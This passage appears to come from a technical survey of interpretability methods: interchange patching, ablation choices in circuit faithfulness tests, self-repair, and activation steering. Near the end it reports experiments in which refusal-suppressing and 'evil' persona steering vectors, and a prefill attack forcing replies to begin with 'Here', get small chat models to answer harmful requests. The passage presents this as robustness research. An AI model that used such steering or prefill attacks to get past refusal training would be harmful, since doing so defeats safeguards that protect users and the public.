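The choice of subspace can determine whether the result is natural. In the Rome-and-Italy example, patching the first axis from (1,1) into (0,0) gave the unreal state (1,0). Patching along the diagonal, $P = (1,1)^\top/\sqrt{2}$, gives (1,1), a natural state. Patching along a direction slightly off the diagonal, such as (0.6, 0.8), gives (0.84, 1.12), which is close to (1,1) but not equal to it.

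Grant and colleagues' argument also applies here. Patches in a fixed subspace always give natural states only if every value inside the subspace occurs with every value outside it. A long cylinder meets this condition for patches along its length, although it isn't a box. A real network is unlikely to meet it for a variable like the city. The state at "Colosseum" presumably includes information about amphitheatres and ancient history, and a patch that changes only the city leaves that information alongside "Paris", a combination few sentences would produce.

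The DAS training objective measures only the output, so it does not penalise such combinations. If two subspaces give the right answers equally often, the objective does not favour the one that produces natural states. Training may then settle on one that works through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states.

### Measuring three methods in language models

To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues reproduced three published kinds of experiment. The first used mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two conditions to a state. They reran Feng and Steinhardt's experiment on how a language model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 100 contexts with four token positions each. Adding the average difference should turn the state for one position in the list into the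 state for another. At every layer, they measured the distance between the patched states and states from text where the entities really were in the swapped positions, then averaged the distances.

The SAE experiment passed 2,000 states from layer 25 of the same model through a publicly available sparse autoencoder and compared the reconstructions with the originals. The researchers chose that layer because it appeared to be the only one with a ready-made SAE in the library they used. The third experiment applied Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how large the subspace should be, to a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. It compared 1,000 patched states with natural states that had the variable values the patch was supposed to produce.

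The Earth Mover's Distance exceeded its baseline in all three experiments. The mean-difference plot showed a visible shift even at the layer with the smallest measured distance. The methods still had high behavioural accuracy, so altered states are common even among methods that produce the predicted answer.

The survey doesn't rank the methods. Each result comes from one experiment, and the experiments use different layers and reference states, so a larger distance for one method may reflect the setting rather than the method. The survey also leaves out the simplest patch, copying an entire residual-stream vector, which would look perfectly natural by this measure.

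Grant and colleagues caution that a shift alone does not invalidate a method, but some later descriptions of their work go further. Nadaf credits them with showing that a non-trivial fraction of large patch effects are spurious, though they did not measure that fraction. Their survey shows that states shift, and their examples of misleading effects come from small networks they built by hand.

### Pulling patched states towards natural ones

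If the objective of DAS ignores naturalness, an obvious remedy is to put it in. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced in earlier work. Suppose the hypothesis has two variables, a landmark's city and the language of the sentence, and a patch should change Rome to Paris in an English sentence. The researcher collects natural states from English sentences about landmarks in Paris and averages them into a target $h_{CL}$. The loss penalises the patched state for being far from this target or pointing in a different direction:

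$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\,\lVert h_{CL} \rVert}.$$

Training then minimises $\varepsilon L_{CL} + L_{DAS}$, where $L_{DAS}$ is lower when the network is more likely to produce the predicted output and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight on naturalness. Training adjusts only the subspace and keeps the network fixed.

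They tried this first on the Boundless DAS experiment. Its variables take continuous values, so the dataset contained few natural states with exactly the right combination, and they had to generate a matching input for each patch. At small values of $\varepsilon$, the distance to natural states fell while patch accuracy held steady. So in this one experiment, DAS had been producing states farther from natural ones than the task required.

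A second version of the loss applies only to the subspaces that encode the variables, and works without the reward for correct outputs. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial data with ten classes, arranged in a grid of two values by five. Each state consisted of these two feature values, with some noise, and 16 further dimensions of pure noise. They trained a small MLP to name the class and then learned subspaces for the two features, once with the ordinary DAS objective and once with the new loss alone. They scored accuracy as the share of patches that produced the predicted class, using classes that they had held out:

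| Training objective | Earth Mover's Distance along the two features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

The distance fell by more than three quarters without reducing accuracy. But this setting is easy for patching, because the ten class centres form a complete grid, in which every value of one feature occurs with every value of the other. Swapping a coordinate between two centres therefore always gives another centre, and only the noise around each centre can make the patched state unnatural. The harder case is a combination that no input produces, such as Rome without Italy in a dataset where the two always occur together. The loss can't help there, because there are no natural states to average.

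To test whether the smaller distance has any practical benefit, they dropped two classes and divided the remaining eight into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one. They trained a separate MLP and subspace on each group, then tested each subspace on the other group. Subspaces trained with the counterfactual latent loss transferred better than those trained on outputs alone. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance during training was associated with lower accuracy on the other group ($R^2 = 0.73$).

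The correlation is strong, but the slope is modest. Accuracy fell by 0.34 for each unit of distance, so reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, as in the first test, would correspond to an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point. The 30 runs also pooled three training objectives, which may have affected transfer in ways unrelated to distance. The errors of the fit are heavily skewed, which suggests that a few bad runs have a large influence on the fit.

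The target, an average of natural states, may not be natural itself. If the natural states lie on a circle, for example, their average is the empty centre. Pulling every patched state towards the average could also remove variation that natural states have. Neither problem would matter much for the artificial classes, which are compact clusters.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the modified loss only in simple artificial settings and that neither version distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones. Liu and Chen (2026) also make the second point in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. A smaller shift is less likely to activate a hidden pathway, but it still can if the pathway's threshold is low enough.

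## Ablation choices in tests of circuits

To test a circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it and compares the output with the full network's. This mixes two runs almost everywhere in the network, whereas patching one attention head mixes them at a single place. The John-and-Mary circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, so testing it means overwriting the outputs of the other 118. The remaining 26 read a residual stream in which most of the attention outputs are replacements.

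The usual result is a faithfulness score, which in these tests compares outputs and not mechanisms. Wang and colleagues, who found the John-and-Mary circuit, computed

$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{mean logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{mean logit difference of the full network}}.$$

The circuit scored 87%. When a circuit scores badly, it may lack a component that the network uses, or the inserted values may have disturbed components that work properly on ordinary text. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

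### Zeros, means, real values and optimised constants

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* as an alternative to replacing activations with zeros, means or values from another prompt (resample ablation). Optimal ablation inserts the constant that keeps the network's predictions closest to the original ones on average. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

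A small example shows how these can disagree. Suppose a component outputs $a = +1$ for questions and $a = -1$ for statements, and that the two are equally common. Its mean is 0, a value it never outputs, so zero and mean ablation coincide. The network's task is to report some other property of the sentence, $t = +1$ or $t = -1$, and the sign of $y$ is its answer:

$$y = t + 3(1 - \lvert a \rvert).$$

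On every real sentence the second term is zero, so the component does not affect the answer. Setting $a$ to 0 gives $y = t + 3$, which is positive whatever $t$ is. The network then gets half the sentences wrong, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the component is essential. Resampling replaces $a$ with another +1 or −1, which leaves the answer unchanged.

Mean ablation can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose that $a$ carries the answer itself, so $a = t$, and that a backup unit supplies the answer only when $a$ is close to zero:

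$$y = a + (1 - \lvert a \rvert)\,t.$$

The component performs the whole task on real sentences. But setting it to 0 activates the backup, which keeps accuracy at 100% and makes the component look unnecessary. Optimal ablation gives the same wrong result because it uses the constant that does the least damage, which here is 0.

Resampling fails in a third network, which relies on cancellation like Grant and colleagues' four-number layer. A second component always outputs the same value as the first, $b = a$:

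$$y = t + 3(a - b).$$

If the researcher resamples $a$ alone, it differs from $b$ half the time. No real input produces this mismatch, although each value occurs on real inputs. When the two differ, the answer no longer depends on $t$, so half of those answers are wrong, which is a quarter of all answers.

| Network | Influence of $a$ on real sentences | Accuracy, zero or mean | Accuracy, resample | Accuracy, optimal |
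|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra term when $a$ is near 0 | None | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Backup when $a$ is near 0 | Decides the answer | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Cancelling pair, $a$ ablated | None, because $b$ cancels it | 50% | 75% | 75% |

In the cancelling network, a circuit that excludes both components would pass a mean-ablation test, since 0 − 0 is zero. It would also pass a resampling test if both values came from the same sentence. If they came from different sentences, a quarter of the answers would again be wrong. So "resample ablation" covers more than one procedure, and its result can depend on how many source prompts the researcher combines.

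### The cases for resampling and for optimal constants

The best-known argument for resampling comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It proposes testing a hypothesis by resampling activations in ways that should preserve the network's behaviour if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a head's output depends only on which name occurs twice, that output should be interchangeable between any two prompts that repeat the same name. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their outputs from any prompt in the dataset. If performance falls, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

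Redwood Research objects that mean ablation can take a network off distribution in an unprincipled way and change its performance unpredictably, and that it removes variation the network may rely on. The first two networks above show how each of these could happen. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which tests circuits with mean ablation, acknowledges the objections but defends the method. It reports that in early experiments, even the resampling part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than activation patching.

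A harder test isn't necessarily better. Li and Janson point out that a replacement can hurt performance in two ways: it deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a network has to choose which of three sports a player is known for, and the researcher ablates the component that supplies the sport. If the replacement is a neutral value, the network has to guess and is right a third of the time. If the value comes from a prompt about a player of another sport, the network could name that sport every time, and its accuracy would fall to zero. The inserted information can also conflict with what the other components carry, so later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

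Li and Janson base their argument for optimal ablation on a short proof. Any method that chooses its replacement independently of the prompt in effect draws a constant at random. Its expected loss is the average loss over those constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. All such methods remove the same information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimum entirely to spoofing.

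They ablated GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLPs one at a time on the John-and-Mary task, and the excess was large. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling. The loss from optimal ablation was 89% of the loss from patching in a prompt with the same wording but different names, which supports the advice to use closely matched prompts. The excess was also large for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges (connections between components), the best circuits had 62% lower loss with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling.

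This is good evidence that zeros, means and resampled values all do damage beyond deleting information. But the optimal constant may still put the network in an abnormal state, because the objective does not favour values that the component really outputs, as the backup example shows. Li and Janson ask how well the network *could* have done without a component, and for that question it is fair to count a backup that never runs on ordinary text. Their answer should not be read as a description of how the network normally does the task.

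### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in how finely they divided the network, whether they ablated components or connections, which values they inserted, and at which token positions. They also differed in whether they ablated the circuit or everything outside it, and whether they destroyed the behaviour in a normal run or restored it in a corrupted one.

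To see how much this matters, Miller and colleagues retested the John-and-Mary circuit. They took replacement values from prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and varied three of the choices:

- *Mean or resample.* Resampling gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components.
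- *Nodes or edges.* Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores.
- *Token positions.* The circuit's description specifies where in the sentence each head matters. Ablating at every position, instead of sparing the specified ones, consistently lowered the score.

Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% by replacing nodes with means at specific positions. But their hypothesis was about edges, and when Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole network did. Other combinations produced scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favored the wrong name.

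Edge ablation also produces a stranger internal state than node ablation. A head may send its original output to one later head and a replacement to another, so the two later heads read different versions of what should be the same residual stream. Unlike in an ordinary run, no single vector describes the network's state at that point.

The choice of ablation can also change which of the network's decisions a circuit reproduces. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 26 heads and separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. Scores were scaled so that ablating everything gives 0 and the full network gives 1.

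| Ablation | Faithfulness of outputs | Same choice when the network is right | Same choice when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

Under resampling, the circuit gets its worst result on the usual score but reproduces the most errors. The network makes too few errors to affect the average much. On a separate test set of 26,000 prompts, it made 225. When Zhang and colleagues restored a selection of omitted heads at particular positions, the share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while the share of correct answers it reproduced fell by less than half a percentage point. The original circuit had therefore left out computations that influence the network's choices on ordinary sentences, although it scored 0.956 under mean ablation.

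The scores also vary widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme scores probably result more from dividing by a very small number than from strange behaviour in the circuit. If the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is only 0.01 in the full network and 1 in the circuit, the score is 10,000%. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging the logit differences before dividing. The 50-point spread is harder to attribute to small denominators, and it means that a circuit can match the network on average while differing from it on many individual prompts.

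Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it. Their clearest example is a small Tracr model, compiled from code, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but can omit it under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, against the correct circuit under zero ablation, and the methods seemed to fail. All three scored perfectly against the correct circuit under resampling, after some adjustments to make two of them work on connections.

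Mean ablation over John-and-Mary prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, because every prompt contains it. Averaging over general web text would also remove much of that information. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which prompts were averaged.

When zeros erase the position information and performance drops, Miller and colleagues count that information as part of a larger task that the circuit now has to perform. Li and Janson would instead call the extra loss spoofing, because the position information was the same for every prompt and so could not help the network tell prompts apart. Miller and colleagues' description is more useful for deciding what a circuit should include, but a low score may come from the replacement, as Li and Janson's description suggests.

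### Realistic prompts, mixed states

If averages hide failures on individual prompts, an obvious next step is to search for the worst ones. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits. For each task they generated 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit on all one million pairs, resampling every edge outside it from the corrupted prompt. They then ranked the pairs by the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities,

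$$D_{KL}(M \,\Vert\, C) = \sum_w M(w) \log \frac{M(w)}{C(w)},$$

where $M(w)$ and $C(w)$ are the probabilities that the full network and the circuit give to token $w$. It is zero if they agree exactly.

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next argument in a Python docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

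The worst John-and-Mary prompts often involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit may be inactive in most sentences but active in romantic ones. If so, these prompts reveal a real gap in the circuit.

The internal states may be unnatural even though every prompt in the search is a plausible sentence or piece of code. The researchers deliberately paired prompts at random, so the ordinary and corrupted sentences could differ in place and object as well as in names. The circuit's heads might then receive some signals about a kiss in one place and others about a different object in another. A large divergence could mean that the circuit lacks a component, or that this mixture disturbed the components it has.

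The docstring results suggest that the errors come from the inserted values. Seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which included an argument called `file`, and the circuit tended to predict `file` even though the ordinary prompt didn't contain it. In the year task, the worst pairs combined a late year such as 94 in the ordinary prompt with 01 in the corrupted one. These prompts call for very different predictions, because few two-digit numbers are larger than 94 and nearly all are larger than 01.

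Grouping the million results by prompt would help separate the explanations. If a sentence about a kiss scores badly with almost every corrupted partner, the circuit probably lacks something needed to process that sentence. If it scores badly with only a few, the partners are a more likely cause.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later components may compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" into the answer, other heads began to do the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer could cause another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which would give the network an obvious reason to learn backups.

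In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads on general text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, excluding its influence on later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. They resampled each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Many heads showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

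Part of this needs no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation makes the divisor 2% smaller. The logit changes by about

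$$0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31,$$

so rescaling alone has hidden more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, they looked at the tokens where the head mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91% of them with resampling, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

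Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair, and that these neurons differ between prompts.

Whether self-repair reveals a natural mechanism is in dispute. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was deliberate. The rescaling result made them more cautious, because the rescaling is a side effect of ablation changing the length of the residual stream. They point out that there may be no input that produces an ablated state, and that training never prepared the network for one. Some of the remaining repair may have similarly mundane explanations.

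They also give reasons to think that some of it is natural. The opposing neurons also subtract in ordinary runs. The backup heads copy names on other kinds of text, so ablation did not create that ability. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving a running guess at the next token. If an earlier head hasn't done some job, the signal that it needs doing remains, and a later head does it. On this view, ablation triggers something that the network does anyway. They acknowledge counterevidence, such as heads that seem to have no backup.

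Newer evidence supports the idea that layers routinely adjust to one another. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in unmodified runs, neighbouring layers tend to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in line with the scale. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing vector, as self-repair would predict.

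The response changes gradually, even for small adjustments around the normal value, so it doesn't look like a special reaction to extreme states. But Patrawala and colleagues caution that the extreme settings create states that don't occur in normal use, and that compensation in those states may have a different cause. They found the correction pattern in only five of seven model families. One of the two exceptions was GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, so this mechanism can't explain the original case.

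*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small by measuring heads' importance while others are already ablated. Its ranking separated backups from other heads with a score of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 when heads were ablated one at a time. The high scores held whether it inserted zeros, means, resampled values or random noise with matching statistics, so the backups are not specific to zero ablation. But all four methods remove a head's normal signal while leaving the rest of the sentence's signals in place, and that combination may be unnatural. The most plausible reading is that the backup heads have a natural ability to copy names, but the conditions that trigger it in these experiments may be artificial.

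How self-repair affects a circuit test depends on what the test ablates. A test that keeps only the circuit also ablates any backup components outside it, so they can't compensate. If the test ablates only the circuit, those backups can compensate for the loss and make a circuit the network normally relies on look unnecessary. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation fixed, to limit how far the network moves from its usual states.

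### What researchers use now

For benchmarks, the standard choice is to patch from a matched prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a public benchmark for interpretability methods that fixes a counterfactual partner for each prompt, so that all methods face the same replacements. They calculate the circuit's score $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and summarise it in two ways:

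$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k) \rvert\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. A circuit that exceeds the full network's performance raises the first measure (higher is better) but is penalised by the second (lower is better). The organisers of a 2025 competition on finding circuits adopted both, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes.

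Individual studies vary more in their choice of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples the edges outside each circuit and compares the result with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, a useful check that the score isn't easy to achieve. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation. Repeating an experiment this way takes little effort and sometimes shows that the result doesn't depend on the type of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. The model went back to ordinary addition on every test, whether the relevant heads were ablated with zeros, means or values matched to each prompt.

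In other cases, a circuit works under one ablation method and fails under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits by patching in activations from corrupted prompts. When it switched to mean ablation, docstring circuits in one Gemma model and one Llama model fell to 0% accuracy, while a circuit for the same task in a smaller Llama model still reached 92%. The paper suggests that sensitivity increases with the number of ablated edges, which would make the smallest and most readable circuits the most dependent on the method.

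Mueller and colleagues justify patching with an argument from several earlier papers, that it only gives components values they would actually take. This is true of each component on its own, and it's an advantage over replacing activations with zeros or means. But patching can still produce combinations of values that wouldn't actually occur, like the cancelling pair, and neither of the benchmark's measures checks for them.

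## Steering vectors and states no prompt produces

Unlike patching, steering adds a vector that the network may never have computed on any input, and the researcher can scale it to any length.

### How strength changes a state

The usual steering vector is the difference between the average states on two sets of prompts, $D_+$ and $D_-$, such as harmful and harmless requests, often at the last token:

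$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x).$$

Subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's to get $v$ cancels whatever the two sets have in common on average. The researcher then adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream, typically at every token position, where $\alpha$ is the strength. If the two sets formed clusters of the same shape, a strength of 1 would move each state in the subtracted set to the corresponding place in the other cluster, and larger strengths would overshoot it.

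The addition changes both the length and the direction of the state:

$$\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\alpha\, h^\top v + \alpha^2 \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

Suppose $v$ is perpendicular to $h$. If $\alpha v$ is as long as $h$, the steered state is 1.41 times as long as the original and points 45 degrees away from it. If $\alpha v$ is twice as long as $h$, the steered state is 2.24 times as long and points 63 degrees away. These strengths are realistic. Luo and colleagues observed that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the state, or longer, and researchers also use large multipliers to check attribution graphs, the circuit diagrams they draw from replacement models.

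Normalisation in the next layer undoes the change in length but not the change in direction. In the two cases above, everything the state carried before steering reaches the next layer at 71% and 45% of its former strength. A strong steering vector therefore adds its own concept but also weakens the rest, including topic and grammar, which may be one reason heavily steered models lose fluency and repeat themselves.

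*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescales the steered state to its original length and limits how far the state can lie along $v$. Because of the normalisation, rescaling doesn't immediately change what the next layer receives, but later layers then add their outputs to a shorter vector, so those outputs have more effect. The paper credits the two measures with improving fluency by keeping states near natural ones. However, the limit also weakens the strongest steering, which might improve fluency by itself.

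*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) reduces the states to their main principal components, computes the Mahalanobis distance there, and treats a steered state as out of distribution if its distance exceeds the 95th percentile. The percentile limit avoids the problem with a fixed threshold of 2, but the method can't detect a shift along the directions that the reduction discarded.

The damage from steering depends on which layers are steered as well as on how strongly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model that the network becomes less reliable as steering pushes a state away from the natural region, which is plausible for a given vector and layer. But *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), which steers models that generate audio, found little or no loss of sound quality at any tested strength when it steered only the layers that control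 the concept. When it steered more layers, quality fell as strength increased.

### Why no prompt matches a steered state

Mishra and colleagues show that almost surely no prompt produces a steered state exactly. This is easiest to understand for a random steering vector. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, and each prompt produces one vector per layer and token. If we steer a single position, the result matches a natural state only if $\alpha v$ is the difference between the current state and one of those vectors. Only finitely many vectors meet that condition, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of meeting it.

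Real steering vectors are not random. They come from the same weights as the states, so they might conceivably line up with them. To rule this out, the proof treats the weights as the variable. Fix a prompt $s$ to steer and a candidate prompt $s'$, and let

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h_{s'}(\Theta) - \big(h_s(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\big) \rVert^2,$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights and $v$ already includes the strength. This is zero exactly when the candidate matches the steered state. If the network's activation function is smooth enough (GELU qualifies, for example), $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $\theta^2 - 2\theta$ is zero only at 0 and 2, and a random $\theta$ will almost surely miss both.

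So the proof only needs one setting of the weights at which $g$ is not zero. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. In the simplest, they switch off nearly the whole network, so that each state is just a token or position embedding and the mismatch is easy to see. Where the two prompts differ only at an earlier token, they add one attention head that attends to that token. Randomly drawn weights therefore almost surely produce no match for this pair of prompts. Since there are finitely many pairs, the same holds for all of them at once.

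The result depends on several assumptions:

- *Weights.* The initial weights come from a continuous distribution. To extend the result to trained models, Mishra and colleagues rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely produce different states and that a finite number of training steps preserves this.
- *Prompts.* Each contrast set has at least two prompts, the prompts vary in length, and no position holds the same token throughout a set. Chat prompts violate the last condition as written, because they all open with the same marker. This probably doesn't matter, since a token shared by both sets cancels in the subtraction.
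- *Exact arithmetic.* The proof treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers store them with limited precision.

The last assumption matters more than it seems to. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take about $10^{19{,}728}$ values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{20{,}000}$ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some different prompts must produce exactly the same stored vector. The sparseness of prompts therefore can't settle whether steered states are reachable on a real computer with a long context. They may still be unreachable, because the vectors that prompts produce may all lie in a small region. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers at low precision.

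A researcher could also choose a vector so that the steered state equals a natural state at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that the states at the next position will then almost surely differ.

### Searching for a prompt anyway

They also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tried two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that gave the model an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each.

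The first search used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its internal states. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next position. On unsteered states, the distance for the correct token was close to zero, and SipIt recovered the prompts. On steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

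This result tells us slightly more than the theorem does. Numerical values differ slightly between runs, so Mishra and colleagues could not require exact equality. They counted a match when the closest token was about ten times closer than the next one. A tiny shift would have passed that test, so the steering shifts, which failed it, were not negligible compared with the gaps between tokens. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at every position, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths, and running it produced the ordinary unsteered response. However, the search considers only prompts of the same length, which leaves out most of the ways a user might try to change the model's behaviour.

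The second search therefore put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. Such examples can make a model stop refusing, as steering does. If they worked the same way, the states on the test request and its answer should have moved closer to the steered ones. In the Llama model they moved farther away as the number of examples grew, even though the model refused less often at 32 and 64 examples. In the other two models the distance rose only slightly.

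Mishra and colleagues infer that the examples and the steering vector get past refusals by different means. This may be right, but the distance is a crude measure, because any long text before a request changes the states that follow. Testing harmless examples of the same length would show how much of the distance comes from this effect alone. Comparing the states along only the refusal direction would also help, since the examples might make the same change there as steering does while changing much else.

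### What unreachability does and doesn't imply

The theorem also covers tiny, harmless shifts, so it doesn't establish whether the later layers behave abnormally. Adding a mean difference can activate a unit that is inactive on ordinary text, but this happens because of how the unit responds, and an odd enough prompt might activate it too. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the question of how close a prompt could come to producing the steered state.

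Their narrower, better-supported practical conclusion is that success in steering is not evidence that a prompt could do the same. This matters for safety research, where people sometimes treat easy steering as proof that a model's safety training is brittle for ordinary users. To illustrate, they compared steering with a simple text attack that forces the model's response to begin with "Here". The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that each model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

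| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while an attacker disturbs its activations. The model trained this way resisted the text attack completely, but steering still worked on it, so a steering test alone would have greatly exaggerated its weakness to this text attack. On the ordinary Llama model, controlling one word of text worked almost as well as steering, although it couldn't have produced the same internal states, so text can produce a behaviour without reproducing the steered state.

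This also helps to reconcile the theorem with a rival account. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that prompts and steering both change how strongly the model believes in a concept $c$, such as a persona, over its alternative $c'$:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

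Steering changes the first term on the right, the prior, and examples in the prompt $x$ add evidence to the second. So a stronger vector should reduce the number of examples needed to change the language model's answers. For Llama 3.1 8B and five personas, predictions from this equation correlated at 0.98 with Llama's answer probabilities at steering strengths held out from the fit. But the predictions concern the probability of "Yes" or "No", and very different internal states can produce the same probability, so steering and prompting can have the same effect on an answer without providing the same evidence about how the network computes it.

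### Straight lines and curved paths

If natural states lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, nearly on the circle, but the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. Manifold steering tries to avoid this by moving the state along a curve fitted to natural states.

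Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested the idea by giving Llama-3.2-1B prompts that contained only long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely followed the same distribution. The internal states that produced these predictions formed a smooth curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100.

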